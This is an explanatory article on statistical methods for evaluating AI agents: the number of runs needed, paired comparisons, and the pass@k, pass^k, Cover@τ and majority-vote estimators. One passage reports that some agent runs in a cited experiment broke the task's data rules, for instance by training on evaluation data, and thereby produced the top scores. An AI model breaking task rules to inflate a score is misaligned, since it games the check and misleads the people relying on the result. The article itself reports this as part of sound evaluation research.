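Ten runs may not be enough for close comparisons. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran models 50 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Single-run scores for one DeepSeek model ranged from 30% to 70%, and two five-run averages of the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points. Their other figures are consistent with this. Phi-4-reasoning had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the difference between two of its five-run averages has a standard deviation of 6.3 × √(2/5), or 4.0 points. With that spread, two equally good models would differ by at least five points about one time in five.

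### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that the evaluators want to detect. Suppose two agents have the same run-to-run standard deviation σ, and each runs the whole benchmark n times. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Under the usual 5% significance test, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

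Δ ≥ 2.8 × σ√(2/n), which gives n ≥ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the required runs for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had observed.

| True difference | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 points | Runs per agent, σ = 1.5 points | Runs per agent, σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

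Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median spread, detecting a one-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes 36,000 attempts for the two agents together. One run of each agent is enough to reliably detect a difference of about six points. These figures account only for variation between runs, so a detected difference shows only that one agent is better on these 500 tasks.

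The formula needs a value for σ, and the standard deviation of a few total scores is a poor estimate. If ten runs have an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7. Detecting a two-point difference would then take between 4 and 29 runs per agent. A better estimate is σ = √(W/N), with W computed from the per-task results. Two runs are enough to start, because W is then half the share of tasks whose result changed. If 20% of 500 tasks pass once and fail once, W is 0.10 and σ is 1.4 points. This calculation assumes that tasks vary independently. If the total scores vary much more than it predicts, the cause may be an outage or another problem that affected a whole run.

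Some differences between agents are too small for most teams to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on their flight-delay task. The six average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107. With three runs of each, the weaker combination scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the combinations apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A team choosing between options this close might reasonably pick the cheaper one.

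A general estimate of pass@1 needs far fewer runs. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several government AI institutes tested two unnamed models on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), running each task ten times. On Intercode, one model had both successes and failures on 49% of tasks, and the other on 57%. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five runs and then leveled off.

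This pattern follows from the square-root rule. Averaging five runs removes 55% of the run-to-run error in a single run, and adding five more removes only another 13 percentage points. Five runs are therefore a sensible default for describing one agent on a benchmark of moderate size. The advice to use ten runs comes from tests with 30 or 40 questions, and the figure of 36 runs comes from detecting a one-point difference.

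### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing a measure of stability beside accuracy. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in individual results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W).

The ICC is 1 when each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when all tasks have the same success rate, so that all the variation is between runs. In the four-task example, it is 0.55.

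The agents attempted each question 64 times. The questions were the 165 public ones from GAIA and 50 from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. Both models in this table could search the web.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |
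| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.063 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.089 |

The last column, calculated from their published ICC and between-task variance, shows that GPT-5's results on a given GAIA question varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's did. This complicates their interpretation of the rise in ICC as a gain in consistency. GPT-4o failed nearly every hard question nearly every time, so its results varied little between runs or between questions, and the small differences between questions kept its ICC low.

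They also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. The ICC is useful for planning an evaluation, but it is a poor test of whether an improvement is real. On FRAMES, GPT-5's accuracy was 13.8 points higher while its ICC was lower. With 64 runs per question, run-to-run variation gives that difference a standard error of about 0.7 points, so GPT-5 was clearly better on those 50 questions.

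Estimating the ICC also takes fewer runs than Mustahsan and colleagues' results suggest. They found that the estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier GAIA levels and after about 32 on the hardest, where GPT-4o's estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Most of that drop comes from their formula, which leaves run-to-run noise, equal to W/m, in the variance of the observed task averages. Zhou and colleagues subtract this noise. With the subtraction, the estimate is about 0.27 with four runs and about 0.30 with 64. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot of two or three runs gave usable estimates on their programming exercises.

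### Publishing the best run

Reporting the highest of several runs raises the expected score, whereas reporting their average leaves it unchanged. If single-run scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the expected gain is 1.3 points for the best of three runs, 1.7 for the best of five and 2.3 for the best of ten. In real runs in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% and Devstral-2 averaged 34.9%, while the best run of each scored 37.0%.

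The best score from ten runs of an agent will beat the score from a single run of an identical agent about ten times out of eleven. The best score therefore tends to overstate pass@1, but it isn't pass@10 either, because it comes from one run through the benchmark that happened to go well.

A team can select for a high score unintentionally, by rerunning an evaluation only when the score looks disappointing, or by trying ten prompts and reporting the winner with the score that made it win. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing a run after looking at the results. Abdin and colleagues report choosing the version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus with the best observed score on AIME 2024, a test with 30 problems. Its score on that test is therefore weaker evidence than its score on AIME 2025, which they didn't use to make the choice. New runs after a selection remove the luck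 of the earlier runs, but only new tasks can show that the choice didn't just suit the old ones.

The highest scores can also come from runs that broke the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, ten of 312 runs violated the task's data rules, for instance by training on data meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from those ten runs. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the differences between the averages.

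Keeping the best attempt is still a good way to get a better program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected rule-breaking attempts, chose the best of three on one set of flights and scored it on another. The median result was 0.0081 higher than for one attempt. The score on the second set measures the chosen program fairly, but it doesn't measure how well the agent does in a single attempt.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

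When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators should subtract one agent's share of successes from the other's on each task. The average of these differences is the difference in pass@1, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. This paired comparison is more precise because the same tasks are usually hard for both agents, and a task that both fail no longer adds to the uncertainty.

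Suppose agents A and B each run the same 500 tasks once. Both solve 150, only A solves 50, only B solves 35, and neither solves the other 265. A scores 40% and B scores 37%. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference, while pairing them by task gives 1.8. The three-point lead isn't enough to establish that A is better with either calculation, but a five-point lead would be convincing only with the paired calculation.

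For one run per task, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. Here those tasks split 50 to 35, which could easily happen by chance if the agents were equally good (p is about 0.13). With several runs per task, evaluators can use the average differences or a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples tasks with replacement and recalculates the difference.

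Pairing helps more when the agents' success rates are more strongly correlated across tasks. In Miller's worked example, both agents have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no run-to-run noise. Miller states that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but these inputs give 1/12, so pairing halves the variance. The same error affects a later example about a test with 198 questions. Miller reports that going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

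Pairing does not reduce the noise from luck in the runs, because the two agents' runs are independent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this "prediction noise" and the noise from the choice of tasks "data noise", and points out that pairing can greatly reduce data noise. Most of the remaining noise may then be prediction noise, which makes extra runs more valuable.

Repeated runs help most when comparing two versions of the same agent. Suppose both score around 34% on 500 tasks and vary from run to run as much as DeepSWE-preview, and that the differences between their true success rates on each task have a standard deviation of 10 points. The paired standard error of the difference in their scores then falls from 2.2 points with one run each to 0.8 with ten. For one agent's score on new tasks, ten runs reduced the standard error only from 2.1 to 1.6 points.

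### More runs or more tasks

With a fixed budget of attempts, adding tasks improves predictions of performance on new tasks more than adding runs per task. The total number of attempts is N × m, so W/(N × m) stays the same however evaluators divide them, while B/N shrinks with every added task. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, with 400 attempts and B five times as large as W, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower the standard error by almost half compared with running 100 tasks four times each.

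Repeating runs can reduce the variance of a single-run score by at most a factor of 1/ICC, or 1 + W/B. Zhou and colleagues measured a median factor of 1.34 on their programming exercises. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most. Their models wrote one answer per request at a low temperature, and about 80% of exercises had the same result in all five runs. Agents can vary more between runs. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the factor is about 2, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 29%.

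This calculation assumes that a new task costs no more than another run, but it often costs much more because someone has to write the task, build its environment and check its grader. Zhou and colleagues show that if a new task costs C times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is √(C × W/B). For example, if an agent's W is roughly equal to its B and a new task costs 25 times as much as a run, five runs per task are best.

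Evaluators who use an existing benchmark usually can't add tasks, so once they have run them all, they can only improve precision with additional runs. They may want to drop tasks to make room for those runs. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) tests how far a benchmark can shrink and still give the same verdict on which of two agents is better. Huang replayed public results in random order and allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and at most 25% undecided comparisons, with every group of tasks represented. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. The replays treat the full benchmark's verdict as correct even when a single task decides it, so some of those verdicts may be due to chance. SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set, failed the test even with 95% of its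 tasks, but it passed with fewer when the better agent had to lead by five or ten points instead of by any margin.

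## Computing pass@k and pass^k from the same runs

Evaluators who have run each task ten times can estimate pass@k and pass^k for every k up to 10 using only the number of successes on each task.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *SPoC* (Kulal et al., 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode into C++ programs of about 15 lines. The system could compile up to B candidate programs and test them on public test cases before submitting one, which also had to pass hidden tests. The main score was the "success rate at B". With B = 100, the system succeeded on 44.7% of the programs, compared with about 25% when it just submitted its most probable translation. The trials weren't independent, because the system tried candidates from most to least probable and, after a compilation error, could penalize the line that had probably caused it.

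Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, but their version uses independent samples and has no final submission. They sampled many solutions to each HumanEval problem from OpenAI's Codex models and counted a problem as solved if any of k samples passed its unit tests. They note that this is the score someone would get by picking the best of k samples with advance knowledge of the tests. One model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100. When they instead chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

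### Counting sets of runs

Running each task five times and recording whether any run succeeded gives a noisy estimate of pass@5, because each task contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Suppose an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times. Now pick k of those n runs at random, without picking any run twice. Write C(n, k) for the number of different sets of k runs that this can produce. A set without any success has to come entirely from the n − c failures, so there are C(n − c, k) such sets. The share of sets with at least one success is therefore

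pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

A set in which every run succeeded has to come entirely from the c successes, which gives the estimator that Yao and colleagues published for pass^k:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

When there are fewer than k runs to choose from, the number of sets is zero. The benchmark's score is the average of these values over tasks.

Both estimators are unbiased if the runs of a task are independent and share one success rate p. Any set of k runs then contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average over all such sets has this probability as its expected value, even though the sets overlap. The same argument works for pass^k, since all k runs in a set succeed with probability p^k.

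When k = 1, each set is a single run. The pass@k formula becomes 1 − (n − c)/n and the pass^k formula becomes c/n. These are equal, so both scores reduce to the average pass@1.

In the four-task example, each task's ten runs contain 252 sets of five. Task 3 had four successes and six failures, so 6 of the 252 sets contain only failures and pass@5 is 246/252. Task 2 had seven successes and three failures, so every set includes a success and pass@5 is 1. Of those sets, 21 contain only successes, so pass^5 is 21/252.

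| | Successes in 10 runs | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Task 2 | 7 | 100% | 8.3% |
| Task 3 | 4 | 97.6% | 0% |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 74.4% | 27.1% |

The extra runs make the pass@5 estimate more precise. Suppose Task 3's true success rate is 0.4. If we run it five times and record whether any run succeeded, the estimate has a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Splitting ten runs into two groups of five and averaging the results reduces that to 19 points, and averaging over all 252 possible sets of five reduces it to 13.

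For large n, the numbers of sets are too large to work with easily. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid this by simplifying the expression and multiplying it out term by term. An equivalent method is to draw one run at a time and multiply the probabilities. On Task 3, the chance of drawing five failures in a row is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6, or 2.4%.

The formulas work only up to k = n, so evaluators can't directly estimate from ten runs how often an agent would succeed at least once in 25. At k = n, the only possible set is all n runs, so each task again contributes 0 or 1. Evaluators who want a usable pass@10 therefore need more than ten runs.

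### Shortcuts that give the wrong score

Putting an agent's overall pass@1 into 1 − (1 − p)^k can overstate its overall pass@k. In the example, p = 0.525 gives a pass@5 of 97.6%, far above the correct 74.4%. (Task 3's pass@5 is also 97.6%, by coincidence.) The agent failed Task 4 in all ten runs, and if it can't solve that task at all, its overall pass@5 can't exceed 75%.

The shortcut assumes that the agent solves each of the four tasks 52.5% of the time. Retrying would help a lot on such tasks, but it does nothing for a task that always fails or always succeeds. The shortcut also gives a pass^5 of 0.525⁵, or 4.0%, when the correct estimate is 27.1%, because it ignores the task that the agent solves every time. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, using the benchmark average overstates pass@k and understates pass^k for any k above 1. More runs don't fix this, because the error remains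 even when the average is measured perfectly.

A subtler mistake is to put each task's observed success rate into the formula and then average the results. For Task 3 this gives 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%, instead of 97.6%. The 92.2% would be correct if the true rate were known to be exactly 0.4, but evaluators have only the observed rate, which varies from one set of ten runs to another. For an agent with a true rate of 0.4, the shortcut gives 86.7% when averaged over all the possible results, while counting sets gives the correct 92.2%.

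This happens because the shortcut is equivalent to drawing five runs from the ten and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same failure can then be drawn several times, which overstates the chance of five failures. For pass^k, the same success can be drawn several times, so the shortcut is too high on average. It gives 16.8% for Task 2, compared with 8.3% from counting sets.

| Method | pass@5 | pass^5 |
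|---|---|---|
| Count sets on each task, then average | 74.4% | 27.1% |
| Put each task's observed rate into the formula, then average | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Put the benchmark average into the formula | 97.6% | 4.0% |

Using the benchmark average is a far worse mistake than using each task's observed rate. The error from using the observed rate shrinks with more runs, and for a task like Task 3 it would be about 0.3 points with 200 runs.

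### Five attempts by two coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues applied both estimators to their ten runs of each SWE-bench Verified task. The last two columns of this table show what the benchmark-average shortcut would have given.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@5 by shortcut | pass^5 by shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
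| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

With five attempts per task and a perfect check, DeepSWE-preview would go from solving about a third of the tasks to just over half, but it would solve fewer than one in six on all five attempts. The shortcut of calculating these scores from pass@1 is wrong by 35 points for DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and by 39 points for Devstral-2's pass^5, so a published pass@1 isn't enough to work out either score.

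Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Both bounds depend on k. With ten attempts instead of five, pass@k would be the same or higher, and pass^k would be the same or lower.

Of the twelve configurations, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 gained the most from pass@1 to pass@5, rising 24.9 points from 35.4% to about 60%. The paper's introduction wrongly presents the 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. DeepSWE-preview has a larger one, with 37.4 points between its pass@5 and pass^5.

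Bjarnason and colleagues also suggest that higher-performing models are more consistent, because the gaps are narrower for Devstral-2 in nano-agent than for DeepSWE-preview. But Devstral-2 has the largest gain of all in the other harness. Switching harnesses changed how much retrying helped at least as much as switching between these two models did.

### Attempts that affect one another

Both estimators allow tasks to differ in difficulty, but they require runs of the same task to be independent. Runs may not be independent when they share something that changes from one batch to the next.

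Suppose a coding agent reads documentation from a cache. On one task, it succeeds 80% of the time when the cache is up to date and 20% of the time when the cache is stale. Both states are equally likely, so a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time. If each of five attempts loads its own cache, the chance of at least one success is 96.9%. If all five share one cache, the chance falls to 83.6%, because a stale cache makes every attempt less likely to succeed. But sharing raises pass^5 from 3.1% to 16.4%.

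*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this holds in general. When attempts share a hidden condition and are otherwise independent, pass@k is at most what the formula for independent attempts gives, and pass^k is at least that. The paper's examples of shared conditions include a prompt template and the state of a cache. A prompt that never changes is part of the agent and does not make the attempts dependent. But if the harness picks worked examples at random once and uses them for every run in a batch, the prompt becomes a shared condition, like the cache.

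Whether 83.6% or 96.9% is the right figure depends on the user. If a customer's five retries would also share a cache, 83.6% is correct. Measuring it takes several batches, because an evaluator who runs everything with one cache will find a success rate near 80% or near 20%, and adding runs to the same batch won't show that the other rate is possible.

As a quick test for hidden dependence between runs, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends comparing the estimated pass^k with the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k. If pass^k is much larger, the runs probably share something. On a benchmark, however, differences in difficulty between tasks produce the same gap. In the four-task example, the two figures are 27.1% and 4.0% even if every run was independent. Restricting the test to one task and one batch doesn't work either, because the pass^k estimate, C(c, k)/C(n, k), can never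 exceed (c/n)^k. A better check is to run several batches, resetting everything between them, and see whether a task's success rate varies between batches by more than chance would explain.

Counting sets of k runs ignores their order, so it can't describe retries in which one attempt affects the next. An agent that keeps notes on why it failed has a different chance of success on its fourth attempt than on its first, and a failed attempt may leave behind edited files that help or hinder the next one. Evaluators can instead treat a whole sequence of up to k attempts as one run, repeat the sequence several times from a clean start, and report how often it succeeds. This measure is closer to the original success rate at B than to the pass@k of Chen and colleagues.

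Some search methods deliberately make attempts dependent on one another. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) introduced PlanSearch, which asks a model for observations about a programming problem, combines them into plans and turns the plans into programs. One search usually produces 300 to 400 programs, many of them based on the same observations. The pass@k estimator then gives the chance that k programs drawn from that particular search include a correct one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may differ slightly from the true pass@k but don't expect a large bias, especially since their main results use k = 200. Confirming that would require several complete searches of the same problem.

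### Rankings that change with k

An agent that leads on pass@1 can fall behind on pass@k. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented sets of success rates on three problems. The rates are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 in the first set and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 in the second.

| k | pass@k with rates 0.001, 0.7, 0.9 | pass@k with rates 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 66.8% | 46.6% |
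| 10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 11 | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 83.9% |
| 100 | 69.8% | 99.8% |

As k grows, the first agent soon solves its two easy problems and then gains almost nothing, because it would need about a thousand attempts on average to solve the third. The second agent has a low but not negligible chance of solving each of the three problems. Wang and colleagues write that the second agent overtakes the first on pass@k at roughly k = 20, but by their formula it is ahead from k = 11. On pass^5, the first agent is far ahead, with 25.3% against 0.03%.

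Reversals also occur with real models. Wang and colleagues compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had a much higher pass@1, but the base model overtook it as k grew. Other base models also often caught up with or passed their instruction-trained versions on two sets of short programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, this happened only with the DeepSeek models. Wang and colleagues argue that the reversals happen because training a model to give one good answer makes its answers more alike, so further attempts add less.

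With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, PlanSearch lowered pass@1 but reached a pass@200 of 77.0%, compared with 55.6% for plain repeated sampling. It also used about 1,430 tokens per program instead of about 240. When both methods were given the same number of tokens, PlanSearch did better only at 10,000 or more per problem. These results come from 2024 models writing single programs, so that threshold is a poor guide to current agents, but the same tradeoff between one good attempt and many varied ones can arise with any model.

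Reporting only one value of k can hide such a reversal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its answer. It reports pass@k at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 because this training can raise pass@1 while lowering the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 samples. Few teams can afford to run an agent 256 times on each task. But with ten runs per task, they can plot pass@k and pass^k for every k up to 10, so readers can see whether two agents' curves cross in that range.

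### Guessing the answer

High values of k also reward guessing. An agent that flips a coin on yes-or-no questions has a pass@5 of 96.9%. If there are 30 possible answers and the agent guesses at random each time, its pass@100 is about 97%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) gives an example from a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. A base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. A model that keeps sampling will eventually produce any answer it has some chance of giving, so a perfect score at that k isn't evidence that it can reason about probability.

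Guessing can inflate an agent's pass@k when the grader checks only a short final answer, such as whether to approve a claim or which of four suppliers is cheapest. It has much less effect when the agent has to produce a working patch. Pass^k largely avoids the problem, since an agent that flips a coin between two answers has a pass^5 of only 3.1%.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which the agent's success rate is at least τ. In the four-task example, Cover@0.2 is 75%, Cover@0.5 is 50% and Cover@0.8 is 25%. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and that the weight shifts toward thresholds near zero as k grows. At k = 100, about 63% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so pass@100 mostly measures whether the agent ever succeeds. They also prove that if one agent's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold,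 its pass@k is at least as high for every k, so the agents' ranking can reverse as k changes only if their Cover@τ curves cross.

In one set of experiments, the training methods GRPO and GSPO produced models with almost the same pass@1 on unfamiliar types of math problems, 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO model solved a larger share of the problems in at least 20% of attempts (22.7% against 20.3%), but the GSPO model solved a larger share in at least 80% of attempts (15.4% against 12.0%). These figures would be more useful than pass@1 to a team choosing between the two models.

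Cover@τ needs many runs, though, because a small error in a task's observed success rate can move it across the threshold. A task with a true success rate of 0.7 has a 38% chance of succeeding in at least eight of ten runs, which would wrongly count it toward Cover@0.8. Cover@τ also requires choosing τ, just as pass@k and pass^k require choosing k.

### Unstable rankings and a Bayesian alternative

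*Don't Pass@k* objects to pass@k because its rankings take many runs to settle. For each of its mathematics competitions, the paper measured how many runs per question it took for a ranking of 11 models to match the ranking from all 80 runs and stay the same. On HMMT 2025, rankings by average success rate took about 44 runs and rankings by the best pass@k score took about 70. On BrUMO 2025, they took 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, even rankings by average success rate didn't reliably settle within 80 runs.

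This comparison favors the average, because the reference ranking was itself based on the average success rate over 80 runs. If the models' true pass@8 scores put them in a different order, as could happen if their pass@k curves crossed like those Wang and colleagues reported, a correct pass@8 ranking would count as a mistake. The paper's simulations are stronger evidence, because every score eventually produced the same ranking and pass@k still took longer to reach it. Even so, a team that wants to know how much retries would help has to estimate pass@k.

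Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive exact variances for the pass@k and pass^k estimators and show how the uncertainty on single tasks carries over to an average over many. *Don't Pass@k* is therefore out of date in also criticizing pass@k for having no exact variance formula, which would force evaluators to resample their results by computer. For performance on new tasks, Miller's standard error still works if each task's pass@k replaces its share of successes. In the four-task example, this gives pass@5 a standard error of 25 points, which is large, as expected with so few tasks.

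The paper's proposed replacement, Bayes@N, is a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the success rate before any runs take place. The default prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the estimate for a task is

(c + 1) / (n + 2).

Bayes@N estimates the success rates of the four example tasks as 11/12, 8/12, 5/12 and 1/12, which average 52.1%. The standard deviation is 5.5 points, which gives a 95% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior) of about 41% to 63%. The benefit is clearest when there are very few results. If an agent succeeds in all three runs of a single task, the ordinary standard error is zero, as if the success rate were certain to be 100%, while Bayes@N estimates 80% with a wide interval. Bayes@N can also handle graded results,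 such as partly correct answers, without a separate method.

However, the paper proves that with the default prior, Bayes@N ranks agents in the same order as the plain average. The more stable rankings therefore come from switching from pass@k to pass@1, and the Bayesian calculation adds only the interval. That interval accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, and the paper warns that the method can't correct a biased dataset. The method can still require many runs. In one simulation with 30 questions, it took about 199 runs per question to separate two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% at 95% confidence.

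Evaluators can replace the default prior with results from a related model, such as an earlier version of the same agent. In simulations, a small amount of this data improved rankings when the new version had few runs. With 16 earlier runs per question, the old results outweighed the new ones, and after more new runs were added, the rankings were less accurate than with the default prior.

The default prior would also be a poor choice for estimating pass@k. The agent failed Task 4 on all ten attempts. With this prior, its estimated single-attempt success rate is 8.3%, which is cautious but tolerable. However, its estimated pass@5 is 31%. On a benchmark with many tasks that the agent can't solve, most of the pass@k score could come from the prior.

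## Scoring a majority vote over runs

A majority vote turns k runs into a single answer without using the grader. The software first puts the answers into a standard form, so that "$1,200" and "1200" count as the same answer, and then returns the most frequent one. If several answers tie, a fixed rule or a random draw picks one. A run that produced no usable answer is normally left out of the vote. The grader then checks only the returned answer. The score maj@k is the expected share of tasks on which that answer is correct. Some developers write it cons@k, for "consensus", as xAI did in a 2025 chart of Grok 3 results.

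Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as self-consistency. They had a model write several chains of reasoning for the same question and kept the answer that most chains reached. The idea is that sound chains of reasoning all end at the same answer, while a model can go wrong in many different ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that using 40 chains per question raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The chains differ only because the software samples tokens at random, so the temperature affects how varied the votes are.

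### Rules that change the count

The same runs can produce very different voting scores depending on how the software extracts and compares answers. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which four runs answered 11/2 and nine answered 5.5. Both are correct, but the software treated them as different answers and split the correct vote. On 500 mathematics problems, a small Qwen model scored 54.9% with nine votes when a mathematical parser extracted the answers. It scored 37.4% when the software accepted only answers in a final box, because more than a third of the outputs had no usable box.

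The way missing answers are counted can change the score even more. On a two-option test of recognizing sarcasm, the older model Vicuna-13B was right in only 28.2% of single responses, mostly because so many responses contained no valid answer. A majority vote over nine responses scored 68.3% if those without a valid answer were left out, and 19.2% if the software counted them as the same wrong answer. Much of the apparent gain from 28.2% to 68.3% came from giving the model nine chances to produce a valid answer. On tests where nearly every response had a valid answer, the way missing answers were counted changed the score by at most 0.3 points.

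Ties matter less but are not negligible. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports ties for the top answer in 7.5% of votes on AIME and 0.8% on a multiple-choice science test, with each vote taken over 50 answers from GPT-4.1. AIME answers are whole numbers, so always breaking ties by picking the lowest would favor small answers, and a random draw is safer. If ties are broken at random and no answers are missing, voting needs at least three runs to improve the expected score. A vote over two runs has the same expected score as a single run, because when the runs disagree the draw picks each answer half the time.

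### Averaging over sets of runs

As with pass@k, evaluators who have more than k runs of each task can estimate maj@k more precisely by averaging the scores of all sets of k runs. A set scores 1 if the correct answer wins outright, 1/t if it is one of t answers tied for first, and 0 otherwise. Gui and colleagues show that this average is unbiased if the runs are independent, and give a way to compute it exactly from the number of runs that gave each answer. With ten runs and k = 5, there are only 252 sets, so a computer can score each one.

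In the four-task example, Task 3 had four correct answers and six wrong ones. Suppose the wrong answers split into groups of three, two and one. The correct answer then earns 141 points over the 252 sets, so maj@5 is 56.0%, compared with a single-run success rate of 40%.

This calculation requires each run's answer, not just whether it was correct, because the result can depend heavily on whether the wrong answers agree. Gui and colleagues give an example with 20 answers, eight of them correct, and a vote over nine of them. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% of the time if they are all different, while the success rate of a single run is 40% in both cases.

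With only the number of correct runs, evaluators can still calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. Let R be the number of correct answers in a randomly chosen set of k runs. If every run gave some answer and all correct answers have the same standard form, then

lowest maj@k = P(R > k/2) + ½ × P(R = k/2)

highest maj@k = P(R ≥ 2) + (1/k) × P(R = 1).

The score is lowest when all wrong answers agree, because the correct answer then needs more than half of the votes to win, or exactly half to tie. The score is highest when no two wrong answers agree, because two correct votes are then enough to win, and a single correct vote ties with all the others. Gui and colleagues prove that every other pattern of wrong answers gives a score within this range and that both ends are possible.

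For the four tasks and k = 5, the formulas give these results.

| | Correct in 10 runs | maj@5 if all wrong answers agree | maj@5 if all wrong answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Task 2 | 7 | 91.7% | 100% |
| Task 3 | 4 | 26.2% | 78.6% |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 54.5% | 69.6% |

The benchmark's maj@5 therefore lies between 54.5% and 69.6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from Task 3, where voting could lower the 40% success rate to 26.2% or nearly double it.

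If some of the failed runs may have given no answer, the upper limit rises to pass@5, which is 74.4% here, because a single correct vote wins when no other run votes. Knowing how many options a question has narrows the range, since a question with three options can have only two different wrong answers. With two options and an odd number of votes, the range shrinks to a single value.

On real benchmarks the range can be too wide to be useful. Gui and colleagues used 80 stored answers to each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, for four combinations of model and reasoning effort. With only correct and incorrect labels, the range of possible maj@9 scores was 16 to 33 points wide, about as large as the differences between the four combinations. Adding the number of missing answers and the number of options narrowed the range to between 8 and 14 points. Evaluators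 could solve this most easily by publishing how many runs gave each answer.

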